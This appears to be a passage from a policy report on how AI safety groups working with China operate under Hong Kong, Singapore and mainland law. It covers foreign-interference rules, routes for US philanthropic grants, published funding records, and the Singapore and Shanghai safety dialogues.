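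There is little sign that officials have used the rule often. According to the Information Services Department's *Regulating charitable organisations*, a government reply to a legislator in July 2026, the tax department withdrew recognition from 1,173 charities in the five financial years to March 2026. Only 11 of them had stopped qualifying as charities. The rest had closed, become dormant or stopped answering the department's enquiries. The government didn't say whether any of the 11 cases involved national security, and the figures exclude rejected applications and don't show why charities closed.

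It can be hard to tell why a charity was removed from Hong Kong's tax-exempt list. Hong Kong Free Press' *Foundation linked to Apple Daily removed from charities list* (2021) reported that a charity linked to the newspaper Apple Daily had disappeared from the list just as the government announced the new rule. But its members were already winding it up voluntarily, which would have been reason enough to remove it.

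The number of tax-exempt charities in Hong Kong rose from 9,709 in March 2022 to 11,079 in March 2026, which suggests that the nonprofit sector as a whole is not shrinking, although new approvals fell from 649 in 2023/24 to 412 in 2025/26. An AI safety group that mainly runs courses therefore has little reason to fear the security rule. A group that tests Chinese models for military uses and briefs foreign governments on the results might lose its tax-exempt status even if prosecutors took no interest in it.

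### Singapore's foreign-interference law

Singapore's parliament passed the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act, known as FICA, in October 2021. Its rules on covert online campaigns took effect in July 2022, and its rules on local people and organizations that foreigners might use as proxies followed on 29 December 2023.

The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Provisions in the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act for Countering Foreign Interference* (2023) explains the proxy rules. Political parties, members of parliament and election candidates automatically count as "politically significant persons". A registrar in the ministry can also designate other people and organizations, including nonprofits, if their activities are directed towards a political end and the registrar considers countermeasures to be in the public interest.

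At first, a designated organization only has to disclose its foreign affiliations and political donations of S$10,000 or more. If the registrar sees a higher risk, the registrar can ban the organization from accepting foreign donations and foreign volunteers, and order it to cut particular foreign ties. An AI safety group with an American donor and an international staff could hardly survive these measures.

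Two Singapore NGOs, Think Centre and MARUAH, came under the stricter donation rules as soon as this part of FICA took effect, because an older law on political donations already covered them. The registrar designated NTUC, the national trade union body, in July 2024, and NTUC (2024) accepted the decision. The first individual to receive a notice was Philip Chan, a businessman who had moved from Hong Kong in 1990 (South China Morning Post, *Singapore designates ex-Hong Kong businessman Philip Chan ‘politically significant’*). In April 2025 the registrar sent notices to four Singaporeans who had declared that they belonged to foreign legislatures or political organizations. None of these cases involved an AI group or a foreign research institute.

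The Ministry of Home Affairs argues that Singapore is especially vulnerable to interference because it is open, diverse and highly connected online. Desmond Tan, who presented the bill to parliament, said the older law covered only money, not foreign affiliations or unpaid help (Tan, in *Second Reading of Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Bill*). Minister of State Sun Xueling told parliament that interference could also come through journalists and academics, and through contacts that look normal at first (Sun, in *Oral Reply to PQ on Avenues for Politically Significant Persons*).

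These are real problems, but a law broad enough to catch contacts that look normal will also worry people who have only ordinary contacts. After Chan's case, the opposition MP Gerald Giam pointed out that other residents with publicly known links to foreign political organizations had not been designated, and in *Political Significant Persons* (2024) he asked the ministry to explain its criteria. A nonprofit would want to know those criteria before it hired staff. If the registrar designates the nonprofit, it can appeal only to the home affairs minister, who may consult an advisory committee. For orders about online content, a tribunal chaired by a Supreme Court judge can overrule the minister.

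FICA also makes it a crime to act covertly online against Singapore's public interest on behalf of a foreign principal. The ministry says this offence does not cover foreigners who comment openly and under their own names. A group that signs its publications and discloses its donors should therefore be fairly safe from prosecution for this offence.

### Public events and foreign speakers

An organizer in Singapore needs a police permit for a public assembly that promotes a cause, or that supports or opposes the actions of any person, group or government. Civicus Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms, calls the country's protest laws extremely restrictive and notes that they apply even to a lone protester, and to indoor events if the public is invited.

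Indoor events are exempt from needing a police permit only if all the organizers and speakers are Singapore citizens and the event avoids religion and racial hostility, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Maintaining Public Order*. Police will not grant a permit for a political event that involves non-Singaporeans. The ministry's reason is that Singaporeans should make their country's political, social and moral choices themselves.

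A closed workshop on testing AI models should not need a permit. But a public lecture by an American researcher who wants governments to ban superintelligence might need one, since it arguably promotes a cause, and police would refuse the permit if they considered the lecture political.

Speakers' Corner, the park area where citizens can demonstrate without a permit, doesn't offer a way around this. The Singapore Police Force's *Advisory On Public Assembly On 11 April 2026* (2026) repeats that organizers must keep foreigners from taking part. A foreign organization needs a permit even to sponsor or promote an event there. Registering a company in Singapore would not necessarily help, because the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Review of Speakers’ Corner Rules* (2016) treats a company as local only if most of its directors are citizens and citizens own most of it.

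Foreigners can speak at an ordinary seminar in Singapore without a work pass, according to Baker McKenzie's *Business travel*. But if the event is "cause-related or directed towards a political end", foreign speakers, organizers, moderators and trainers need a Miscellaneous Work Pass, which allows assignments of up to 60 days. The Ministry of Manpower's *Eligibility for Miscellaneous Work Pass* says a Singapore-based organization must sponsor the application, so a local company would be useful. Sponsorship doesn't guarantee approval, though. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Rejection of Miscellaneous Work Passes* (2017) announced that two Christian preachers had been refused, and called the pass a privilege and "not an entitlement".

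### New Naratif and its foreign donors

New Naratif is a website that covers politics in Southeast Asia. In February 2018, two Singaporeans involved in it, Thum Ping Tjin and Kirsten Han, applied to register a company called OSEA Pte Ltd. They wanted OSEA to provide editorial services to the site and organize workshops in Singapore, including sessions called "Democracy Classroom". A British company that ran the website would own OSEA.

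ACRA refused in April, saying that registration would be contrary to the national interest. In *Rejection of Application by OSEA Pte Ltd to Register* (2018), it called the company's purposes "clearly political in nature". It also objected to a US$75,000 grant that the British parent had received from a Swiss foundation linked to George Soros's Open Society Foundations, a network that ACRA said pursued a political agenda around the world. It mentioned reports that the network had funded campaigners in Ireland as well as Human Rights Watch, which had called for changes to Singapore's laws and political system. ACRA said foreign philanthropies could support whatever they liked elsewhere but could not fund Singaporeans who took part in domestic politics.

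New Naratif replied that the concern about foreigners using it was unfounded. ACRA answered in its *Rejoinder to Statement from New Naratif* (2018) that it made no difference whether the donors were involved in day-to-day work. ACRA also counted money from the site's roughly 420 members in 17 countries. In *Appeal against Rejection of Name Application for OSEA Pte Ltd* (2018), New Naratif pointed out that ACRA now seemed to object to individual foreign donors as well as foundations. The finance minister dismissed the appeal that September.

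ACRA objected to politics within Singapore, so an AI safety group with no interest in the country's elections is in a different position. ACRA has registered the Singapore AI Safety Hub, so AI safety is evidently not a barrier in itself. But some of ACRA's reasoning could apply to a foreign-funded group. ACRA objected even though the grant had gone to the parent company abroad, so a group can't rely on keeping American money in an American parent. ACRA also judged the donor partly by its other grants, which is a rather broad standard, since almost any large foundation has funded something political somewhere.

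### The expulsion of Huang Jing

Huang Jing, an American citizen, was a professor of US-China relations at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, where he also directed a research centre. On 4 August 2017 the government cancelled his permanent residence and his wife's, and said it would permanently ban both from returning.

The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Cancellation of Singapore Permanent Residence (SPR) Status* (2017) called him "an agent of influence of a foreign country", without naming the country. The ministry said he had knowingly worked with that country's intelligence agents to change Singapore's foreign policy. It alleged that he gave prominent Singaporeans what he claimed was "privileged information" about the country, and recruited others to help him. A senior colleague at the school had passed some of this information to very senior officials, who declined to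 act on it.

Huang said he had done "everything required by Singapore law", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese-American professor appeals decision to expel him from Singapore*. Reuters' *Singapore rejects US academic's appeal against expulsion* (2017) reported that the government rejected his appeal within the month. The government had used its immigration powers, so it didn't have to prove the accusation at a criminal trial. If the ministry's account is right, Huang's conduct was very different from ordinary research. Outsiders have no good way to check, because the announcement included no evidence.

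### A group with American money and Chinese contacts

Suppose a company limited by guarantee in Singapore gets most of its budget from an American foundation, and its staff meet Chinese officials several times a year to discuss frontier AI risks. None of the Singapore rules described here bans foreign grants to nonprofits in general. Discussing how American and Chinese laboratories should handle dangerous models is not obviously an attempt to influence Singapore's politics, and Singapore's government promotes international work on AI safety.

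The same company would have less freedom to operate under Hong Kong's security laws. In Singapore, the more likely risks for an open, foreign-funded group are a refused registration, a designation under FICA or the loss of someone's visa. These are milder than prison, but officials can impose them without going to court first.

The company would take a bigger risk if it tried to change Singapore's own policies, for example by publishing a paper urging the government to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced chips in Singaporean data centres. A registrar could easily see that as American money being used for a political purpose in Singapore, even if the company cared only about AI safety. Working with a government agency, as FAR.AI has done, is much safer.

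Private messages would need even more care. A Chinese official might tell the staff something in confidence and suggest that they pass it on to a Singapore ministry. This would be normal and useful in many unofficial talks, but it would also resemble part of what the government accused Huang of doing. The difference would be whether the staff were secretly working for the other side, which is hard to prove afterwards. The staff could protect themselves by telling the ministry in writing who sent the message and who paid for the meeting, or by asking the official to send it through the embassy.

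## How money reaches these groups

Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from the United States. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders. It expected its teams to give about US$1 billion in 2026 for work on AI risks and catastrophic biological risks, according to a recruitment notice from that year, Coefficient Giving's *[CLOSED] GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. To receive some of this money for work on China, a group has to comply with both American tax law and the law of the place where the money arrives.

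### The two American tests

A private foundation in the United States, typically endowed by a rich person or family, can give to an American charity with little formality. If it gives to a foreign organization without the proper checks, it owes a tax of 20 percent of the grant. If it then doesn't correct the mistake, it can owe a further tax equal to the whole grant. A foundation normally avoids these taxes in one of two ways.

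The first is an **equivalency determination**, a finding that the foreign organization would count as a public charity if it were American. The foundation usually relies on a written opinion from a tax lawyer or accountant, who reads the organization's governing documents and accounts. The organization must have only charitable purposes, pay no profits to owners, stay out of election campaigns and leave its assets to charity if it closes. It normally needs a broad base of support, and a large gift from one private donor counts only partly toward that. A young nonprofit that depends on a single grant may find this requirement hard to meet, though the rules give new organizations some leeway.

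The other is **expenditure responsibility**, which puts the burden on the grant instead of the recipient's legal status:

1. The foundation looks into the recipient's managers and record before it pays.
2. Both sides sign an agreement that limits the money to a stated charitable purpose, rules out lobbying and requires the recipient to repay anything it misspends.
3. The recipient keeps the money in a separate fund and reports on it at least once a year.
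4. The foundation reports the grant in its own tax return, which anyone can read.

Even a business can receive money this way if the project is charitable. Individuals who give their own after-tax money can skip both tests, but they get no US tax deduction.

AI safety donors use these arrangements. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants, mostly funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its public list labels a US$269,000 grant from 2023 "Equivalency Determination". Companies can also receive grants. The list includes two from 2024, totaling US$1.2 million, to an American limited liability company, HitRecord AI Safety Project LLC.

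### US$100,000 to a Beijing company

Suppose an American foundation wants to pay for a Chinese-language guide to testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. There is a good case for one. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Chinese laboratories test for frontier risks far less than American ones do, because they already have so many legal duties that they don't add voluntary tests. The people best qualified to write the guide work at a Beijing social enterprise that is legally an ordinary company.

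The foundation's board and lawyers have to approve the grant first, though none of the following issues rules it out. The company has shareholders, so it would almost certainly fail an equivalency determination, and the lawyers would choose expenditure responsibility instead. They would also check the company and its owners against American sanctions lists. They might ask whether the guide could do harm because, as Sheehan pointed out, learning to test a model for a capability can indirectly help someone build that capability.

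Mainland law blocks the grant. The Overseas NGO Law applies to the foundation, and a business can't be its partner in filing a temporary activity with the police. Article 9 of the law also bars funding "in disguised form", so relabelling the money would not help.

The company's bank is a separate obstacle. Under a 2009 notice from the State Administration of Foreign Exchange, which controls money crossing the mainland's border, a company that receives a donation from an overseas nonprofit has to show its bank proof that the donor legally exists and a notarized agreement stating what the money is for. The notice is older than the Overseas NGO Law and was written on the assumption that companies can take such donations. A bank today would probably also ask for the police filing, which the company would not have.

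The foundation has two ways to rescue the project, and neither is very good. It could find a public university to act as its partner, file the activity and send the money to the university's account, but the people it wanted to fund would then no longer be in charge of the project.

The foundation could instead hire the company to write the guide and treat the payment as a fee. A foreign business can buy research from a Beijing company under an ordinary contract, with an invoice and the usual taxes. When a foreign nonprofit does the same, the police could reasonably say that it has entrusted the company with carrying out the nonprofit's own activity in the mainland, which Article 9 forbids. The risk would be smaller if the foundation bought a report that the company already offered to other customers.

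### The same grant to a Hong Kong nonprofit

A US$100,000 grant can reach a Hong Kong nonprofit without any official's approval. Hong Kong has no exchange controls, and the nonprofit doesn't have to report the grant to a supervising department. It must be a legal entity, however, to sign the grant agreement and hold the bank account. AI Safety Hong Kong had no legal entity when it asked for funding, so it could not have signed such an agreement in its own name.

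Section 88 status would help a group with an American equivalency determination, since it shows that Hong Kong's tax department accepts the group's purposes as charitable. It would not be enough on its own, because the American test also has rules on sources of support. A grant to a group without Section 88 status would probably go through expenditure responsibility.

The ban on lobbying in that agreement might be read to cover comments on government policy, such as those AI Safety Hong Kong sent the city government on its Five Year Plan during an official consultation. American tax law mostly uses "lobbying" to mean trying to influence legislation, so comments on a plan should be allowed, but it would be sensible to confirm this before signing.

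The bank may then hold up the transfer while it asks who the donor is and what the project involves. Once the money arrives, the nonprofit has to keep separate records for the foundation and include the grant in its annual audit.

The group also has to consider the national security laws. A testing guide involves none of the hostile acts in Article 29 of the 2020 law, so taking foreign money for it is not an offence. But the police might demand the group's donor records, so it can't promise the foundation confidentiality. A cautious foundation might withdraw for that reason alone, especially if the project included interviews with laboratory staff.

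If the Hong Kong group wants Beijing researchers to do part of the work, it comes under the Overseas NGO Law like any other organization from outside the mainland.

### The same grant to a Singapore nonprofit

No ministry has to approve the grant in Singapore either, unless the registrar has already restricted the group's foreign donations under the foreign-interference law. The funder would probably use expenditure responsibility for a grant to a new company limited by guarantee, at least until the company had a few years of accounts and more than one donor. The company's bank would ask much the same questions as a Hong Kong bank.

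Once the US$100,000 is in Singapore, the nonprofit can use it to pay local staff, commission a translation or fly people in from Beijing for a workshop. This is the easiest of the three routes if the whole guide can be written in Singapore.

Suppose, though, that the guide needs US$40,000 for writing in Singapore and US$60,000 for experiments by the Beijing company. The Singapore nonprofit is also an overseas NGO, so forwarding the US$60,000 to the company raises the same problems as a payment from America. Paying one of the company's engineers personally doesn't avoid them, because the law bars individuals as well as organizations from accepting the money.

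The American rules also apply to money that the Singapore group passes on. Under expenditure responsibility, the grant agreement will normally limit payments to other organizations, so the Singapore group would need the foundation's permission to make them. If the foundation had chosen the Beijing company from the start and used the Singapore group only to pass on the money, American tax law would treat the US$60,000 as a grant to the company. The foundation's lawyers would then have to check the company as if the foundation were paying it directly.

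A commercial Singapore company might have more freedom, since the Overseas NGO Law may not cover it. It could order experiments from the Beijing company and pay the invoice. But if an American foundation had supplied the money for exactly that purpose, the police could still treat the payment as a disguised grant.

The US$60,000 can fund work with mainland researchers more safely if it stays outside the mainland. The Singapore nonprofit could rent computing power, run the experiments itself and invite the Beijing engineers to comment on the results. The guide might be worse, because the people who know Chinese models best would have only a small role in the project.

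### The argument over fiscal sponsorship

A group can avoid much of this paperwork by using a fiscal sponsor. The foundation makes an ordinary grant to the sponsor, a charity that pays the group's bills. If the sponsor is an American public charity, the foundation doesn't have to apply either of the tests for foreign grants. The sponsor must still control how the group spends the money abroad.

Sponsors commonly keep 5 to 10 percent of the money they receive for a group. On the US$12,365 that AI Governance Exchange's two founders raised, that would have been roughly US$600 to US$1,200, less than the US$3,000 or so that the group expected to pay each year for a Singapore company's director, secretary and address. On US$100,000, the fee would be US$5,000 to US$10,000, so a sponsor becomes the more expensive option as a group's grants grow.

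Sun needed the formal status that a sponsor provides. She said in her appeal that the project had to incorporate before it could apply for grants that require a formal organization or accept payment for work with other groups.

Sun reasonably worried that an American sponsor would make the group lose its neutrality, but a sponsor doesn't have to be American. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended US$505,000 for the AI Futures Project in 2024 and listed Epistea, a Czech association, as the receiving charity. In 2026 it named the Singapore AI Safety Hub's company as the recipient of US$553,000 for another project, Neo Research. That company didn't exist when Sun wrote her appeal in early 2025, so she may have had no suitable local sponsor. A group in her position today could ask the company to sponsor it.

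Her project had also already accepted some American involvement by raising its money on Manifund, whose legal entity is an American charity called Manifold for Charity. A Chinese university that objected to an American sponsor might see little difference between that and raising money through Manifund.

Other groups have used sponsors temporarily. The fund's 2025 grant to the Singapore AI Safety Hub went through Impact Academy Limited, and its 2026 grant went to the hub's own company. The Safe AI Forum received one 2024 grant through FAR.AI and another through its own institute. But the Oxford China Policy Lab, a research group in Britain, has used the same American charity as its sponsor in every round since 2022.

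### Grants on the public record

Most of the publicly reported funding for AI safety work involving China has gone to Western organizations. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists two grants to the Safe AI Forum that Open Philanthropy recommended. The Packard Foundation has funded the forum's International Dialogues on AI Safety. The table also includes the relevant entries from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pays its matching pledges only if a group raises money from other sources.

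| Recipient | Funder or adviser | Amount | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford China Policy Lab, 2022–2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | US$2,357,000, plus up to US$445,000 in matching pledges | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
| Safe AI Forum, 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | US$580,000 | FAR.AI |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | US$500,000 | The forum's own institute |
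| Safe AI Forum | Open Philanthropy, in Good Ventures' records | US$1,167,513 in two grants | Not specified |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2025 and 2026 | Packard Foundation | US$300,000, then US$150,000 | The forum's own institute |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub, 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | US$300,000, plus up to US$36,000 in matching pledges | Impact Academy Limited |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub, 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | US$474,000, plus up to US$496,000 in matching pledges | The hub's own company |

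Grants to the Safe AI Forum and its dialogues total almost US$2.7 million, more than 200 times what AI Governance Exchange raised. The gap illustrates how uneven the funding is, although the comparison is a little unfair because the Safe AI Forum brings famous scientists together and AI Governance Exchange was two people with a newsletter.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list includes no organization recognizably from the mainland or Hong Kong. Concordia AI, AI Safety Hong Kong and AI Governance Exchange are all absent. The mainland rules might explain why Concordia is missing, but not why a Hong Kong or Singapore group would be. Perhaps AI Safety Hong Kong and AI Governance Exchange never applied, or were too small or too new.

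Public grant lists are also incomplete. In *April 2023*, a report on the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants for AI safety, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote that 52 of 327 grantees had asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, which were worth US$1.41 million. The total covers every kind of project and doesn't show how many involved China. But people with family or colleagues in Beijing have a better reason than most to ask for privacy, so a missing entry is weak evidence that a group has no foreign donor.

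### Coefficient Giving looks for a China specialist

Funding for this work may soon grow. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving set out to hire more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists, with a deadline of 17 May. One of the advertised posts was for a China specialist, who would look for projects that help people in China work on AI safety or help Chinese and Western experts work on it together. Coefficient Giving gave the International Dialogues on AI Safety as an example. Applicants had to be fluent in Mandarin and have a strong background in China studies.

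ChinaTalk advertised the jobs on the day Donald Trump and Xi Jinping began a summit at which AI safety was expected to come up. It told readers that Coefficient was set to fund more work on the United States, China and AI.

Coefficient Giving said in the notice that its biggest constraint was people, not money, which may help explain why there has been so little of this funding. A grantmaker who can't read Chinese has trouble judging whether a laboratory in Hangzhou takes a safety guide seriously, or whether an applicant knows the officials they claim to know. One specialist could make a large difference, because Coefficient's grantmakers in these fields are each responsible for more than US$10 million a year on average. A China portfolio of that size would be nearly four times all the published support for the Safe AI Forum.

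But the job advertisement shows only what Coefficient Giving intended. Coefficient has closed the notice, and it is not clear whom it hired or which grants followed. A specialist would also face the same mainland rules as everyone else. Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, was open to applicants worldwide, but a Beijing company that won a grant would still have had no simple way to receive the money. The extra money will probably go mostly to groups in Singapore, Britain and the United States.

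### What the groups themselves disclose

The best disclosure from a group based on the mainland is in Concordia AI's May 2024 report on AI safety in China. Concordia said that it was independent and that no government or political group funded it. It also disclosed consulting fees from "various companies in mainland China, Hong Kong, and Singapore", and said that none of this business was related to the report. It doesn't seem to have published a fuller account in the more than two years since.

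Concordia did not name the companies or say how much they paid. It also did not mention private foundations, which are neither governments nor political groups, so its statement neither confirms nor rules out money from them. Selling advice is the natural way for a mainland business like Concordia to support itself, but it is not known whether the fees cover most of its costs.

Consulting income also creates a conflict of interest. Concordia's 2024 report criticized Chinese laboratories by name, saying, for example, that DeepSeek's technical paper lacked concrete safety measures. Readers can't check whether any company the report discussed was a client. Concordia deserves credit for raising the problem itself, but a list of clients would have been more useful than its assurance that the analysis was objective.

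Sun's appeal is easier to follow because Manifund publishes donations. The project raised US$12,365 of its US$20,000 goal from seven donations. Three donors left comments and gave US$365 in total, so the other four donations must have come to US$12,000. The project had raised nothing the year before. This was a fragile start for an organization that hoped to act as an intermediary between two governments, because its funding depended on a handful of people who found it on one American website.

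AI Safety Hong Kong had also raised nothing when it applied to Manifund for between US$20,000 and US$85,000. Manifund has since approved the project, which allows people to donate but doesn't mean that anyone has. No up-to-date total could be found.

An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote a review on the same page for Manifund's experimental rating system. The review warned that some funders may avoid work connected to China because it is politically sensitive, but it didn't name any funder that had refused. The warning is plausible, but it is not evidence that the group has lost funding for this reason.

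### Independence from the state, and suspicion from both sides

People who favour foreign grants can argue that a mainland group that wants to study severe AI risks would otherwise have to take money from the state, which then has a say in what it studies, or sell services to companies that it may need to criticize. A foundation in California has no stake in whether a report embarrasses a Chinese ministry or a developer in Shenzhen. It can also pay for work that nobody will buy, such as teaching students or translating research. AI Safety Hong Kong's volunteers thought that US$20,000 would keep their whole programme going for another year, but no company has an obvious reason to fund it.

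This argument is strong, but a group that is independent of a state can still depend on a handful of donors. In 2026, Moskovitz supplied about nine-tenths of the unconditional funding that the Oxford China Policy Lab received through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round. His foundation also funded Open Philanthropy's grants to the Safe AI Forum. A few donors could therefore reshape this small field by changing their minds. The Packard Foundation, for example, halved its support for the dialogues between 2025 and 2026, though it gave no reason and may have planned the reduction in advance.

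Foreign money can also make officials in Beijing and Hong Kong suspicious. In 2024, Tallinn gave US$500,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists meet. In the same year he gave US$300,000 to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the American export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. A donor can sincerely support both scientific dialogue and export controls. But Singapore's company regulator judged New Naratif's donor partly by its other grants, and a Chinese official could easily judge Tallinn the same way.

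Even a grant's label can cause trouble. The Packard Foundation files its 2026 grant for the dialogues under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". This is probably just the name of an internal budget, but a Chinese scientist who has to explain the meeting to a university security office would not want to find it in a public record.

Suspicion also comes from the West. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) accused universities including MIT, Stanford and Oxford of working extensively with two Chinese laboratories that it linked to state surveillance. It said the resulting papers repeatedly acknowledged American and British government funding. The accusation concerns academic research, not AI safety nonprofits, but a foundation that paid for joint safety work with a state-backed laboratory could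 expect similar criticism. An American donor may worry more about that criticism than about how Beijing might act.

A base in Singapore does little about either problem, because the donor is the same. It changes where the money is held and which police force can ask about it. Sun's plan would have been more convincingly neutral with some money from Singapore or elsewhere in Asia, and perhaps the founders hoped to find it later.

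A group can ease suspicion, for example among journalists in Washington, by publishing the names of its donors, and it should do so if all of them are uncontroversial. The decision is harder for a group whose staff live or have relatives on the mainland, because the list could give the police in Beijing a reason to ask questions.

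## Meetings and international engagement

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, unofficial talks between experts from different countries Track 2, and talks that mix experts with officials Track 1.5. AI safety groups mostly work on Tracks 1.5 and 2, since they don't need authorization to discuss research. Singapore's government hosted large AI safety meetings with Chinese and Western experts in 2025 and 2026. But many of the same people also meet in Shanghai, and the US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI directly, so it is unclear how much an offshore venue still adds.

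### What a venue provides and what an office adds

Singapore's most practical advantage is that Chinese and American citizens can both make short visits without a visa. Chinese citizens have been able to stay visa-free for up to 30 days since February 2024. By contrast, an American normally needs a visa to attend a conference in Shanghai, and a Chinese researcher needs one to attend a conference in San Francisco.

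Both sides also have to accept the host. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025) that AI safety had been a focus of Singapore's digital policy dialogue with China the year before. She also said that Singapore had worked with the United States to align their approaches to AI governance. A government that talks to both countries is well placed to settle a dispute over a guest list or a speaker's title.

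Between meetings, someone has to circulate drafts, chase comments and find out which official needs to approve an invitation. An office provides local staff for this work. Staff who live in Singapore, for example, can talk to a regulator months before a meeting and are still there afterward when a participant wants to follow up.

### April 2025 in Singapore

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, took place in Singapore in late April 2025. Teo said about 8,500 people took part. The government scheduled its own safety meeting, the Singapore Conference on AI: International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, for 26 April, when many of those researchers were in the city. Specialists from Beijing or Berkeley who were presenting papers at ICLR could attend both without asking their employers to approve another trip.

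The meeting produced a list of research priorities, which Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) published as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. An eight-member committee wrote a draft before the meeting, drawing on research agendas from companies and government institutes and on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs. The organizers sent the draft to every participant, revised it several times in response to written and spoken comments, and kept the points on which researchers broadly agreed. The participants came from 11 countries and took part in a personal capacity.

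Fifteen of the people listed in the document came from mainland institutions. Eight were from Tsinghua University, including committee members Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin. The others came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Concordia AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had staff on the list, but no commercial Chinese AI developer did. The 2025 meeting therefore connected Western companies with Chinese academics much more than with Chinese companies.

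The priorities fall into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** covers methods for measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities and for the risk of losing control of a system, as well as secure ways for outsiders to examine a model without stealing it.
- **Development** covers how to specify what a system should do, build it that way and verify the result.
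- **Control** covers monitoring a system after its release and intervening when something goes wrong.

The document also argues that rival companies and countries gain by sharing safety knowledge that gives them very little competitive edge, because an accident anywhere can hurt everyone. Song and colleagues compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information on aviation safety.

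This is a good argument for sharing risk thresholds or incident reports, but a weaker one for sharing tests that could help someone build a dangerous capability. People who accept the general principle can still disagree about which tests are safe to share.

The organizers also left AI policy research out of scope, which made agreement easier because nobody had to take a position on chip exports. The consensus is therefore poor evidence that Chinese and American experts could agree on the questions that most divide their governments.

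### What followed in 2026

Singapore held a second exchange on 18 and 19 May 2026, which led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). ICLR took place in Brazil that year, so the exchange could evidently attract people without a large conference nearby.

| | 2025, from Song and colleagues | 2026, from Bengio and colleagues |
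|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| People listed from mainland institutions | 15 | At least 22 |
| Mainland members of the planning or steering committee | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
| Mainland technology companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Concordia AI's role | Two contributors | Steering committee, one of three lead writers, secretariat |

The arrival of Chinese companies is the most important change. A document with contributors from both Huawei and OpenAI is unusual because Huawei has been under American export restrictions for years. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which works on China's technical standards, also contributed.

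Concordia's larger role is the best available evidence of what a local office can add. In 2025, Brian Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng were ordinary contributors. By 2026, Tse was on the steering committee and Oskar Galeev was a lead writer, while Ng and Jonathan Lee worked in the secretariat with officials from the Singapore regulator IMDA. Concordia had based Lee, the project manager, in Singapore by July 2025.

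Concordia's Singapore office may have helped it go from guest to organizer, and the timing fits, but its staff may simply have impressed their hosts the first time. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, also had someone in the secretariat, so a base in Singapore may not have been necessary.

The new document adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had occurred despite efforts to prevent harm. It also focuses more on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and estimates that they are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, which are systems that can act on their own. The principles include ensuring that people can interrupt an agent and giving it no more access than it needs.

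### Meetings inside the mainland

Foreign scientists can meet Chinese colleagues in Shanghai as well as in Singapore. Shanghai hosts the World AI Conference every July, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes it as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues. Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 conference, and Xi Jinping attended for the first time in 2026.

Concordia AI held its own Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum there in July 2026. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the speakers included Bengio, Xue Lan, Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen, former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson and UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill. They discussed open-weight models, global governance and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

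Bengio, Xue and Zhou had all served on the steering committee in Singapore that spring. Singapore therefore can't be the only place to bring such people together. Because Concordia is a Beijing company, it can also organize an event in Shanghai without the police filing that a Singapore nonprofit would need.

Two of the first four International Dialogues on AI Safety were held in mainland China, and none in Singapore or Hong Kong. They took place near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. The dialogues end with a public statement, and in Shanghai the participants, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, used it to call on governments to agree on verifiable red lines for AI behaviour and on developers to show that their systems are safe before releasing them.

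Foreign groups can also approach the China AI Safety and Development Association. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the French AI Action Summit in February 2025, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported. Its founders describe it as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

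The word "counterpart" could mislead, because the association is a network rather than a single institute. Paul Triolo, who attended the 2026 Shanghai conference, writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that a network suits the way Beijing governs strategic technologies, through overlapping bodies with different specialties. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds tools for testing models, while Tsinghua works on governance and international standards.

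A foreign institute that wants to compare testing methods can therefore find capable people to talk to, but may not find anyone who can commit Chinese developers to using those methods. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory could demand access to another company's model before release. The laboratory also builds its own models, so its rivals might not want it to examine theirs.

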